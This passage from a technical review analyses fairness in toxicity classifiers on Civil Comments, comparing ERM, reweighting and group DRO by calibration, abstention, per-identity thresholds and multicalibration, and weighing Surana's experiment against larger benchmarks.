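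The choice of measure can't explain everything, because average accuracy also improved with abstention in the group DRO models that Jones and colleagues trained. The experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Training comments | 269,038, all with identity labels | 160,000, most without |
| Training groups | 4 | At least 22 |
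| Smallest group | 2,446 comments | About 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005, falling to 0 |
| Length of training | Best of three passes by worst-group accuracy (the first) | Two passes |

Large groups and selection by worst-group accuracy both make a stable result more likely. In Surana's run, the background also ended with 83% of the group weight, probably because of how the batches were sampled, so the model may not have minimised the worst group's loss. The most likely explanation is that a shift made confidence unreliable and that the scores of harmless background comments were close enough together for the curve to rise.

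The saved scores could be used to test this by subtracting 2.44 from every group DRO log-odds score and redrawing the curve. If the shift is the cause, the new curve should fall nearly as steeply as ERM's, because the two models' overall AUCs are close (0.928 and 0.940). If the curve still rises, the model makes confident errors that subtracting a constant can't remove. A histogram of the background scores would show whether they are bunched, and a new run that samples all groups equally would show whether the weights mattered.

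### Reweighting and abstention

Reweighted ERM falls between the other two methods in Surana's comparison. Its risk drops smoothly as moderators review more comments, but less steeply than under ERM. Some of its confident false alarms remain after abstention, since it scored a tenth of the harmless comments about white people above 0.9.

The results of Kuzmin and colleagues are more favourable to reweighting. They tested seven ways of reducing bias, including weights that balance every combination of group and label, much like Surana's. On biographies with the same gender imbalance as the training data, two of the other methods lowered accuracy by only 0.9% and 1.5% but increased the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, by more than 25% and 34%. So a method that barely lowers accuracy can still make a model's uncertainty scores much worse at identifying its errors. The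 balancing weights did not have this effect on the biographies, and they offered the best compromise between fairness and abstention on both datasets.

The results also depended on the test data. Every method that had reduced bias made abstention worse on the original, imbalanced tweets, but improved it when Kuzmin and colleagues balanced the two dialects within each label in the test tweets. This is the same disagreement as the one about group DRO, since a method that protects rare combinations looks better when the evaluation gives them more weight.

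### Methods that make abstention fairer

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* that if scores are calibrated within every identity group, raising the confidence threshold never lowers any group's accuracy or precision. Among comments with a confidence of 0.7, the classifier is right 70% of the time in every group, so deferring the comments with the lowest confidence always removes those it is most likely to get wrong. The gaps between groups may still not close. The guarantee also covers each group's comments as a whole, so accuracy on a group's toxic comments can stay at 50%, as in the calibrated example above.

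Bu and colleagues add a penalty during training to bring the model closer to this condition. They fit a separate classifier for each group on top of the network's internal features. For each comment, they then compare how well the label is predicted by its own group's classifier and by a randomly chosen group's classifier. If its own group's classifier does better, the group still carries information about toxicity that the features lack, and the penalty pushes the network to change them. They tested the method on Civil Comments, again with mentions of Christianity as the attribute.

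A site that cares equally about toxic and benign comments, despite their different numbers, needs a different deferral rule. In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) proved that a single confidence threshold is optimal for average error but generally not for the average of the groups' error rates or for the worst group's error rate. Their groups are sets of labels. When toxic and benign are each a group, the best rule uses one constant threshold for calling a comment toxic and another for calling it benign. A site could, for example, require more confidence to clear a comment than to flag one.

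Reweighting the training loss and then deferring by confidence doesn't produce this rule. The right weights depend on how many comments of each label the classifier still decides after deferral, which fixed weights can't reflect. Narasimhan and colleagues leave an ordinary model unchanged and estimate the weights and thresholds afterwards. On a large set of photographs with many rare categories, this method lowered the balanced error and narrowed the gap between common and rare categories.

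More elaborate measures of uncertainty haven't solved the problem so far. Jones and colleagues also estimated confidence by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much a prediction varied, but the results were no better for the worst-performing groups.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises most fair abstention methods for relying on confidence scores or user-chosen thresholds, and for checking only broad groups. Confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups most, because a model with little data about them is rarely certain. The paper proposes deciding such cases consistently with the larger groups they belong to, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every fair fixed decision. For toxicity, that would mean using evidence from a larger set of comments to judge those about a rarely mentioned identity, which helps only if people insult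 the smaller group in much the same way as the larger one.

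## Which corrections after training can repair which failures

A developer can adjust unreliable scores without retraining the model. The usual way is to use labelled comments held out from training to fit a rule that converts the model's scores into better ones. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) proves that, with enough data, such a rule can make a classifier perfectly calibrated without lowering its AUC. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) adds that a small held-out set can make the guarantee too weak to be useful, and that the scores may need further correction if the incoming comments change.

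Surana is more pessimistic, concluding that later corrections inherit the failures of the training method. Apart from abstention, the evidence consists of temperature scaling on all three models and per-identity thresholds on ERM. Other corrections are more flexible. In this table, z is the log-odds of the original score:

| Correction | Rule | Needs the identity when scoring | Ranking | Calibration | Abstention |
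|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | No | No change | Fixes scores that are all too extreme or too cautious | No change |
| Platt scaling | a × z + b | No | No change | Also fixes a shift shared by all comments | Can change |
| Subtracting a known shift | z − shift | Yes, unless all comments share it | Can change BPSN and BNSP AUC | Fixes an identity's own shift | Can change |
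| Per-identity thresholds | Flag if the score exceeds the identity's threshold | Yes | No change | No change | No change if confidence still means distance from 0.5 |
| Multicalibration | Adjust by identity and score bin | Yes | Can change all three AUCs | Fixes each identity at each score level | Can change |

### One or two numbers for all comments

Temperature scaling divides every comment's log-odds by the same positive number T. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Neither changes the ranking of comments or moves a score across 0.5, so the AUCs, the decisions at 0.5 and the order in which moderators receive comments stay the same.

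Platt scaling, in the form that Futami and Ishida use, multiplies the log-odds by a and adds an intercept b. Developers fit both methods by minimising cross-entropy on held-out comments. Setting the derivative for b to zero gives

Σ (corrected score − label) = 0

so the average corrected score equals the toxic share. Temperature scaling has no intercept, and nothing forces its average to be right.

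The three kinds of comments from the abstention example show the difference. An upward shift of 2.44 has turned calibrated scores into inflated ones:

| Comments | True chance of toxicity | Shifted score | Best temperature (T = 0.72) | Intercept of −2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 44% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The best temperature lowers the ECE only from 0.22 to 0.17. It improves the scores of the 800 easy comments, but it moves the score of 0.90 further from its true value and cannot change the score of 0.50. Adjusting the intercept restores every score exactly.

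### A temperature of 1.0 for three different models

Surana searched for the best temperature between 0.5 and 5.0 and got 1.0, meaning no change, for ERM, reweighted ERM and group DRO. This is unsurprising for ERM, which had an overall ECE of 0.013, but seems strange for group DRO, which had an ECE of 0.134.

This is less strange if group DRO's main problem was a shift. Correcting the low scores of harmless comments requires a smaller T, correcting the inflated high scores requires a larger one, and the two effects partly cancel. Under the normal approximation from earlier sections, a model with an AUC of 0.940, a base rate of 8% and an upward shift of 2 has a best temperature of about 0.88. A search in steps of 0.25 or 0.5 would select 1.0, although steps of 0.1 would select 0.9.

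T = 1 is harder to believe for reweighted ERM. That model scored several harmless comments above 0.99 and many toxic ones below 0.5, and a higher temperature reduces the loss on confident mistakes. T = 1 is the exact optimum only if z × (score − label) sums to zero over the validation comments. Getting the same value for three such different models suggests a coarse grid or a failed search. Anyone with the validation scores could compute that sum to check whether T = 1 is optimal.

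Surana's explanation is that temperature scaling corrects uniform shifts and that none of the three models has one. Both claims are doubtful, because temperature scaling changes the spread of the log-odds, not their location, and Surana describes group DRO as shifting benign scores uniformly to the right. Surana also says that group DRO decoupled confidence from correctness. But its AUC is 0.928, against 0.940 for ERM, so its scores still separate toxic from benign text nearly as well. By the result in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, recalibrating them on enough held-out data could produce calibrated scores with an AUC of at least 0.928.

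### Subtracting the shift

If training adds a known shift to the log-odds, the developer can subtract it afterwards. For reweighted ERM, the shift is log((1 − b)/b). For group DRO, the shift also includes log(q1/q0), provided that training sampled the groups equally.

The formula is reliable only if the network learned the ideal solution, and Surana's reweighted model didn't. Its scores for toxic comments about white people were already too low, averaging at most 0.49. Subtracting the theoretical shift for that identity would lower a score of 0.49 to 0.27. For group DRO, however, subtracting about 2 from every comment's log-odds would probably remove much of the miscalibration without requiring identity labels.

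It is safer to estimate the intercept than to assume it. A shared intercept is easy to estimate from 20,000 validation comments, but one for each identity is not. If the scores are otherwise calibrated, an intercept's standard error is about

1 / √(Σ s(1 − s))

where the sum runs over the identity's validation comments. With groups as large as those in the test set, this comes to about 0.14 for comments about white people, 0.24 for gay or lesbian people and 0.4 for Jews. An error of 0.4 turns a correct score of 0.30 into 0.22 or 0.39. For small groups, the correction can therefore add as much miscalibration as it removes. Pulling their intercepts towards the shared one would limit the damage.

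### A separate threshold for each identity

Surana also left ERM's scores alone and changed the point at which the site flags a comment. For each identity, the search tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on the validation data and kept the one that brought the identity's error rate closest to the background's. These were the error gaps on the test data. The last column converts the changes into comments, assuming that the background's error rate stayed the same:

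| Identity | Gap at 0.5 | Gap at its own threshold | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.199 | +0.197 | Less than one |
| Muslim | +0.093 | +0.112 | About 5 more |
| Christian | +0.038 | +0.030 | About 4 fewer |
| Female | +0.036 | +0.047 | About 6 more |
| Male | +0.051 | +0.047 | About 2 fewer |

One comment about white people accounts for 0.0036, so a change of 0.002 may just be bootstrap noise. The other changes are small and go in both directions.

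Surana blames a tail of harmless comments with extreme scores, but ERM produced almost none. A simpler explanation is that no threshold can lower the error rate for comments about white people to the background's 4.5%. If a comment with score s is toxic with probability s, flagging it is wrong with probability 1 − s and leaving it is wrong with probability s, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors. The normal approximation puts the lowest possible error rate for these comments at about 27%, and ERM's measured rate was 24%. Matching the background would take a model that is much better at distinguishing toxic comments about white people from harmless ones.

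Setting separate thresholds for different groups can equalise one kind of error while making the other worse. In the earlier calibrated example, raising the threshold for comments about gay people from 0.5 to 0.77 would lower their false positive rate from 8.6% to the background's 1.4%, but the site would miss 77% of the toxic ones instead of 46%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is crude, but for some definitions of fairness no other rule based on the same scores is more accurate. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) shows that this is true when a site must flag equal shares of every group and the scores are ideal. If false positive and false negative rates must both match across groups, the best rule may also need to add random noise to the scores of the group the model classifies more accurately, which deliberately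 makes decisions about that group less accurate.

### Multicalibration, step by step

One intercept per identity assumes that all scores for that identity are off in the same direction. Reweighted ERM's errors don't fit this, because it scored many toxic comments about white people too low and a few harmless ones far too high. Multicalibration can correct both. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea. Applied to comments, their algorithm works like this:

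1. Sort the comments into score bins, and form a cell for each combination of an identity and a bin.
2. In every sufficiently large cell, compare the average score with the toxic share among held-out comments.
3. If the difference in some cell exceeds the tolerance, add it to every score in that cell, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
4. Put the comments into bins again, since their scores have moved, and repeat until no cell needs correcting.

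The repetition matters when comments mention several identities. Suppose that 250 held-out comments all score 0.30. Of these, 100 mention only gay people and 20 are toxic, 100 mention only Black people and 40 are toxic, and 50 mention both and 25 are toxic. The gay cell then looks perfect, with 45 toxic comments out of 150, but only because two errors cancel:

| Correction | Only gay people | Only Black people | Both |
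|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Black cell at 0.30: add 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Gay cell at 0.30: subtract 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Gay cell at 0.43: add 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Black cell at 0.43: subtract 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All three scores end up equal to the toxic shares, even though comments about both identities were not specified as a separate group. Surana's rule, which assigns each comment to the first matching identity, would have hidden the overlap.

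The loop has to end because adding the difference d to the scores in a cell that holds a share w of the comments lowers the average squared error by w × d², and that error can't fall below zero. For the same reason, the correction does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated score has a squared error at most 6α above the original model's, where α is the tolerance. They also prove that large changes to the scores are improvements.

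The method needs many labelled comments, because chance alone moves the toxic share of 50 comments by about 0.07. Ignoring constants, the general guarantee would require tens of billions of labelled comments for a tolerance of 0.05 and a group as rare as comments about gay people in Surana's data. Experiments therefore have to show whether the method is useful for toxicity.

### Gains on Civil Comments

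Jin and colleagues replaced the loop with a single round of fitting. Their correction adds up many small decision trees. Each tree tests two conditions, such as whether the original score is at least 0.6 and whether the comment mentions Muslims, and adjusts the score accordingly. Standard software fits the trees by minimising squared error, without any bins. If a second round could reduce the squared error by at most e, the multicalibration error is at most √e, apart from rounding. On Civil Comments, a second round brought no improvement.

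They compared the trees with older methods, each tried with six different numbers of bins:

| Correction | Worst-group smoothed ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.119 |
| Matching each group's average score to its toxic share | 0.071 |
| Repeatedly correcting the worst cell | 0.065 to 0.091 |
| Fitting all identities together within each bin | 0.037 to 0.046 |
| Trees | 0.025 |

The trees did much better than matching the averages, so the errors were not just a single shift for each identity. However, the comparison doesn't include Platt scaling or any other correction that ignores identity. That baseline matters because Hansen and colleagues removed about half of their worst group's error with one shared curve.

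Futami and Ishida did include it. They corrected five BERT models trained by ERM, with these average results:

| Correction | Overall ECE | Worst-group ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 0.098 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.108 |
| Multicalibration | 0.014 | 0.092 |

The standard deviations of the worst-group figures are between 0.076 and 0.098, so no method has a clear lead for the worst group. Temperature scaling raised the overall ECE. Platt scaling did better with most of the label information withheld, reaching an overall ECE of 0.006 when fitted on toxic comments plus unlabelled ones. Less information can't be an advantage in itself, so the figures with full labels probably understate what Platt scaling can do.

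Two differences may explain why multicalibration helped much more in Jin and colleagues' experiment than in Futami and Ishida's. Jin and colleagues started from a model that was poorly calibrated overall, which left more to repair. Futami and Ishida used a loop that weights each cell's error by the cell's share of all comments, so it may stop before correcting a small cell with a large error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by measuring the error relative to the cell's size.

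None of these experiments corrected a model trained by reweighted ERM or group DRO. These models have larger initial errors, and the case for multicalibration is strongest for them, but the evidence is missing.

### Multicalibration combined with abstention

Calibrated scores also make it easier to decide what moderators should review. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) shows that one multicalibrated score can serve any combination of error and review costs, because the costs alone determine which scores to send for review. If reviewing a toxic comment costs 0.3 times as much as an error, and reviewing a benign one costs 0.1 times as much, moderators review every comment scored between 0.125 and 0.75. A site that hires more moderators can change this range without changing the model.

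Suppose the score is calibrated overall and its average is accurate within each of a sufficiently rich set of subgroups. If the site then defers every comment with a score between ε and 1 − ε, the classifier makes few errors. It also defers hardly more of any group's comments than the best abstaining classifier for that group, out of a chosen class, would.

This guarantee does little for rare identities. It allows an excess of ε, measured as a share of all comments. Comments about gay people make up 0.65% of Surana's test set, so with ε = 0.05 the guarantee would hold even if moderators had to review every one of them. The classifiers in the comparison must also never make errors in one direction. When labels are debatable, almost no classifier could meet that condition without deferring nearly every comment. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their methods on synthetic data, so the effect on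 toxicity scores is unknown.

### Errors that no correction can find

All these corrections use only the score and, in some cases, the identity, so two comments that match on both must get the same new score, whatever their wording. Under ERM, the harmless comment about how often police shoot white people scored 0.68, and another that reads "is an old white guy. The irony is overwhelming" scored 0.65. Under group DRO, they scored 0.98 and 0.14. No reasonable correction of ERM's scores could have separated them that far, because it would have had to raise 0.68 to 0.98 while lowering 0.65 to 0.14.

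For the same reason, an intercept can't raise ERM's low subgroup AUC for comments about white people. Multicalibration can reorder comments within a group only where higher scores correspond to lower toxicity.

Surana is therefore right that later corrections can't identify the harmless comments with extreme scores, but they can make those scores less overconfident. Under reweighting, at least 13% of the comments about white people that scored above 0.99 were harmless. Multicalibration with enough data would lower the scores of all of these comments, harmless or toxic, to 0.87 or less. A site that deletes everything above 0.99 would then delete none of them, and one that defers everything between 0.1 and 0.9 would send them all to moderators, adding to their work.

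Corrections after training can therefore repair shifts in scores, but not mistakes about particular comments. Group DRO's high ECE and useless abstention curve seem to be mostly the result of shifts. The low subgroup AUC for comments about white people comes from mistakes about particular comments, and it was also present under ERM.

### The price of using identity labels

To apply a correction that depends on identity, a site must know which identities each new comment mentions. Raters can't label every comment before it appears, so the site needs a second classifier to detect mentions. Xian and Zhao show how to use that classifier's predictions when they are uncertain. To flag equal shares of each group, the site averages the groups' thresholds, weighting each by the predicted chance that the comment belongs to that group. With a threshold of 0.7 for one identity and 0.5 for everything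 else, a comment with a 30% chance of mentioning the identity gets a threshold of 0.56.

This works only if the detector is multicalibrated, meaning that among comments with the same toxicity score and the same predicted chance of mentioning the identity, that chance matches the share that do mention it. A detector that recognises "Muslim" but misses coded insults would fail this test, because its mistakes would be concentrated among toxic comments. Xian and Zhao also prove that detector errors can reduce accuracy more when a site enforces equality more strictly.

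Using the labels may be objectionable even when they are accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that singling out groups by sensitive attributes can be illegal. Here the labels describe what a comment is about rather than who wrote it, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since people often write about their own group.

The purpose of a correction also matters. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering this group's predicted risk to equalise error rates would harm its members, as would predicting their risk from ancestry alone. Calibrating within the group avoids both harms. Calibrating toxicity scores by identity is justified for the same reason if the raters' labels are fair. Separate thresholds and ranking shifts also hold comments about different groups to different standards of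 evidence.

They also create an incentive to cheat. Suppose a site lowers the log-odds of every comment about gay people by 1.52, the amount that would balance the two kinds of ranking error. Someone could then add a friendly remark about gay people to a threat that scores 0.80. If the remark left the model's own score unchanged, the correction would lower the threat's score to 0.47.

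## Whether other experiments show the same trade-offs

Surana trained each classifier once, and most comments in the training data have no identity labels, so any difference between the three objectives could be specific to that experiment. Larger experiments on Civil Comments provide an independent check on errors at a threshold of 0.5 and, to a lesser extent, on calibration.

### Balancing methods on identity comments

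*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the broadest comparison, covering 20 training methods on 12 datasets. For Civil Comments, they trained BERT, tried 16 random settings of each method and repeated the best one with three random seeds. Their test set has 71,854 entries, which equals the combined size of the eight identity groups in the *WILDS* test set. A comment about Black women therefore counts twice, and comments that mention no identity are absent.

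About 17.9% of these entries are toxic. With that share and the reported accuracies, we can work out how many comments each method flagged. The last two columns are per 10,000 entries, of which about 1,790 are toxic:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Precision | AUC | ECE | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 57.8% | 0.900 | 0.081 | 1,250 | 910 |
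| Reweighting | 72.5% | 50.8% | 0.895 | 0.120 | 1,390 | 1,350 |
| Square-root reweighting | 71.7% | 52.5% | 0.897 | 0.103 | 1,360 | 1,240 |
| Resampling | 73.3% | 50.2% | 0.893 | 0.122 | 1,400 | 1,390 |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% | 0.888 | 0.122 | 1,380 | 1,410 |

Compared with ERM, group DRO catches about 130 more toxic comments and wrongly flags about 500 more harmless ones. Reweighting and resampling, which picks comments from every group equally often, make nearly the same trade-off. Under group DRO, worst-group accuracy rises by 6.9 points, close to the 7.4-point rise in the share of all toxic comments caught.

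This looks like the upward log-odds shift derived earlier for balanced training. A site could get much the same result by lowering ERM's threshold. Under the normal approximation, if ERM flagged as many harmless comments as group DRO does, it would catch about 78% of the toxic ones, compared with group DRO's 77%.

Square-root reweighting is consistent with the same explanation. Taking the square root of every weight halves the ideal shift, and in the experiment it raised ECE by a little over half as much as full reweighting did. It kept most of the gain in worst-group accuracy.

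As in Surana's experiment, balancing the groups makes calibration worse and slightly lowers the overall AUC (by 0.012 under group DRO here, and by 0.011 in Surana's experiment). But Surana's reweighted model gave many toxic comments about white people scores that were too low, while the reweighted model here flags more comments of both kinds. Surana also found a large difference in ECE between reweighting and group DRO, but here there is almost none.

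Group size may explain part of the disagreement. The smallest training group here has 1,003 entries, so the standard formula gives no comment a weight above about 9. Surana's weights probably reached about 25 for toxic comments about gay people and the cap of 50 for those about Jews, which makes a network more likely to memorise individual comments. Surana's group DRO run had a different problem, because it put 83% of the group weight on the background.

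### Two ways to misread the calibration figures

Yang and colleagues' expected calibration error (ECE) compares the classifier's confidence in its decisions with how often those decisions are right. When toxicity scores are shifted upward, the classifier is overconfident when it flags a comment and underconfident when it clears one, and these errors partly cancel. The reported ECE can therefore understate the errors in the toxicity scores but, apart from small binning effects, can't overstate them.

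So ERM's scores for identity comments were off by at least about 0.08 on average, and there are enough entries that chance explains very little of this. This is firmer evidence of miscalibration than Surana's small groups provide, but some of the miscalibration may come from how Yang and colleagues chose their models. They picked the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, which favors models that flag more comments. Under the normal approximation, a calibrated classifier with ERM's AUC would flag about 13% of these comments, while ERM flagged 22%.

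A classifier with a high ECE can also rank comments well. CVaR DRO, another method in the benchmark, puts extra weight on the comments with the highest loss, without using groups. Its ECE was 0.329, but its AUC was 0.898, almost the same as ERM's. Since its accuracy was 83.5%, the most likely explanation for the high ECE is that nearly all its scores were close to 0.5. Temperature scaling could correct much of that, although it can't correct a shift.

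Across their datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision and higher calibration error (ECE), and they call this a fundamental trade-off. That description is accurate for precision, because catching more toxic comments with the same ranking means flagging more harmless ones. The trade-off with calibration is less fundamental, because it arises from the benchmark applying a threshold of 0.5 to every model, so a model can flag more comments only by raising its scores. A site can instead keep calibrated scores and lower the threshold.

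### How much the identity labels contribute

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer identity labels. Without them in training, reweighting, resampling and group DRO balanced only toxic against benign comments. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Identity labels used for | ERM | Reweighting | Square-root reweighting | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and choosing the model | 63.7% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
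| Choosing the model only | 63.2% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Neither | 63.2% | 59.3% | 68.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% |

Group DRO gained 6.3 points over ERM without any identity labels in training, nearly as much as it gained with them. Precision fell from 57.6% to 52.0% and ECE rose from 0.078 to 0.123, but the AUC hardly moved (0.898 for ERM and 0.899 for group DRO). Most of group DRO's benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to come from flagging more comments of every kind, which requires no knowledge of identities. (The models in the top row have a small advantage, because Yang and colleagues chose them by their results on the test set.)

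One method in the benchmark trains a network normally, with ERM, then freezes everything below the last layer and retrains that layer on balanced samples. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.1%, slightly above group DRO. The features ERM had learned were evidently good enough for that result, and only the final decision rule had to change.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports similar results from 50 settings of each method, each run five times. Worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments was 61.3% for ERM, 72.0% for reweighting by group, 71.8% for discarding comments from the larger groups, and 69.9% for group DRO. The standard deviations were between 1.2 and 2.0 points, so it is uncertain whether simple balancing is better than group DRO, but there is no sign that group DRO's moving weights helped. Using sampling to balance only toxic against benign comments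 reached 67.5%, more than half of the gain from balancing groups.

The good result for discarding data is consistent with the earlier estimate that full balancing would leave Surana with about 1,800 comments, because this data has fewer groups. The paper describes a coarse version of Civil Comments with four groups, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any identity. The smallest has 12,731 comments, so cutting all four to that size would leave about 51,000.

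### Choosing which model to keep

Identity labels matter more when developers choose which trained model to keep. When *Simple data balancing* chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points with group reweighting, 15.6 with ERM, 14.9 with group DRO and 10.4 with discarding data, averaged over four datasets. Poor selection can therefore lower worst-group accuracy by more than a better training objective raises it.

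Yang and colleagues propose a way to select models without identity labels. They measure each model's accuracy on toxic and benign comments separately, then keep the model whose lower score is highest. Averaged over methods and datasets, models selected this way scored less than two points below those selected by identity group.

That average is misleading for Civil Comments. The last two rows of the table show that reweighting lost 10.6 points, group DRO 8.0 and resampling 7.2, which put all three below ERM. This is probably because this rule favours models that are about equally accurate on toxic and benign comments overall. Such models flag many more comments, and harmless comments about frequently insulted groups are the first to cross the threshold. Square-root reweighting raises the scores less, and it lost only 1.5 points.

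The criterion used to select a model also creates a conflict between kinds of fairness. On Civil Comments, the model with the lowest ECE had worst-group accuracy 14.4 points below the best available, and the model with the highest AUC was 8.2 points below. If a developer compares ERM with group DRO but selects both models by average accuracy, the results may reflect the selection rule more than the training objectives.

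### Recent records in worst-group accuracy

Newer work mostly tries to raise worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds a training penalty that discourages a network's internal features from encoding shortcuts such as identity words. It reports the best worst-group accuracy on every dataset it tested, and notes that exceeding the low 70s on Civil Comments is difficult for most methods. The highest figure in Yang and colleagues' comparison was 73.7%, so progress since 2023 has been slow.

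*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) aims for robustness without group labels in training or validation. For text, it reports worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and the gap between them, and it treats a small gap as a sign that a model isn't biased towards certain groups.

All of these figures depend on decisions at one threshold, so they don't show how the classifiers rank comments, whether scores are calibrated or what happens when a site abstains. A small gap can also accompany poor performance. In Yang and colleagues' results, the gap is 21.7 points for ERM, 11.2 for group DRO and 8.9 for resampling. But half of the comments that resampling flags are harmless, and part of its smaller gap comes from lower average accuracy.

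Scores are also hard to compare between papers because the number of groups varies. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization* uses 16 groups in its main results and four in a separate comparison, to match earlier work. Accuracy on a pooled group is roughly an average over the identities in it, so it hides which identity has the lowest accuracy and how low it is. The 77.6% that LaBonte and colleagues reached with four groups is therefore not directly comparable with 73.7% on 16 groups.

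### How the groups are drawn

Grouping also affects training. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built training sets with a deliberate shortcut and then varied the groups that each method used. In their version of Civil Comments, toxicity coincided with mentions of gender in 87.5% of the training examples. They split the data in half by whether a comment mentioned religion, and made the link stronger in one half (95%) than in the other (80%). In the test data, toxicity was unrelated to mentions of gender or religion. ERM's accuracy fell from 88.6% on data with the shortcut to 72.6% on data without it.

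Group DRO and resampling worked when the groups combined the label with the attribute behind the shortcut, which here means toxicity and gender. Random groups and groups based on toxicity and religion generally did no better than ERM, or did worse. Averaged over four datasets and both methods, accuracy on the worse-off half was 70.5% for ERM, 69.9% when the groups used the attribute that defined the halves, and 77.9% when they used the attribute behind the shortcut. A site that sees a gap for comments about religion might therefore need to balance its data by a different attribute.

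The AUCs stayed about the same when Alloula and colleagues used finer identity groups, replacing "any gender" with separate groups for men and other genders, and "any religion" with Christianity. Performance declined when more than 10% of group labels were wrong, but the two methods still beat ERM. That result is mildly reassuring about the missing labels in Surana's data, although labels missing from most comments are a different problem from labels that are sometimes wrong.

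The AUC rose in these experiments, whereas balancing lowered it slightly for both Surana and Yang and colleagues. The difference comes from the test data. Alloula and colleagues removed the link between identity and toxicity from theirs, so a model that ignored gender had an advantage. In ordinary test data from Civil Comments, comments about some identities are toxic more often, and a model that ignores this ranks comments a little worse. Which result matters more depends on whether a site's operators expect users to insult the same groups as often as users did in the training data.

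### Comments that mention several identities

Surana assigned each comment to the first matching identity on a list, which loses information when a comment mentions several. In the larger *WILDS* dataset, 108,121 training comments mention at least one of the eight identities, according to *Simple data balancing*. Yang and colleagues count each mention separately, which gives their training set 148,304 entries, or 1.37 per comment. Keeping only one identity per comment would discard about 27% of these mentions.

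Surana lists the rule as a limitation of both training and evaluation, but the test group sizes discussed earlier suggest that it applied only to training. In training, identities near the end of the list lost comments to those near the top. Their groups became smaller and their weights larger only because of the order of the list.

None of these schemes separately addresses insults aimed at a combination of identities. Counting a comment about Black women under both "Black" and "female" gives it more influence, but a model can do well on both groups and still misclassify comments about Black women.

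### Raters and their disagreements

Every experiment above uses yes-or-no labels, and Yang and colleagues say they did not consider the effect of wrong labels. The labels limit how high worst-group accuracy can go. If 55% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, ten of them rate it, and five votes are enough for a toxic label, the comment gets that label 74% of the time. A classifier that predicted exactly what share of all possible raters would call such comments toxic would still get about 26% of the labels wrong. If one group contains many disputed comments, no training objective can raise its accuracy far above 74%.

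ERM gives disputed comments the same weight as any others. Reweighting raises their weight only if their group is small, while group DRO can keep raising it during training.

The ranking of the methods also depends partly on whose judgement defines toxicity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of labelling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. If the odds of a toxic label for comments about homosexual people rose by the same factor, the base rate for these comments would rise from 28% to 39%, and the ideal shift under reweighting would fall from 0.93 to 0.43. Some of ERM's apparent false positives would become correct decisions, and methods that lower the scores of identity comments relative to the background would look worse.

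### Random seeds and the choice of network

When Yang and colleagues used identity labels both to train and to choose the model, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across repeated runs was 1.1 points for ERM and 1.2 for group DRO. The gains of 7 to 10 points over ERM in that setting are therefore convincing, but the differences among reweighting, resampling and group DRO are much less so.

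ECE varied even less, by at most 0.009 for these methods. Surana's overall ECEs, 0.042 for reweighting and 0.134 for group DRO, differ by about ten times that amount, so the gap is unlikely to come from an unlucky seed and more plausibly comes from differences in the training set-up. Surana used a step size of 0.001 for group DRO, at the bottom of the range that Yang and colleagues searched, while *Simple data balancing* used 0.1.

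The network can matter as much as the objective. Yang and colleagues tested several on Civil Comments with identity labels available. The last column is for deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on validation data with balanced groups:

| Network | ERM | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.2% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa | 63.1% | 68.2% |
| DistilBERT | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 51.9% |

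The worst-group accuracy of DistilBERT, the network Surana used, was 6.6 points below BERT's under ERM but only 2.1 points below after retraining. An experiment on DistilBERT may therefore make balancing look more valuable than it would be for BERT. GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, did far worse than the others in both columns. All four models are small by current standards, and the comparison doesn't show whether larger ones need balancing at all.

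### Transfer to social media posts

Surana also tested the ERM model, without further training, on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. The AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, little better than chance, and the BPSN AUCs were close to 0.5.

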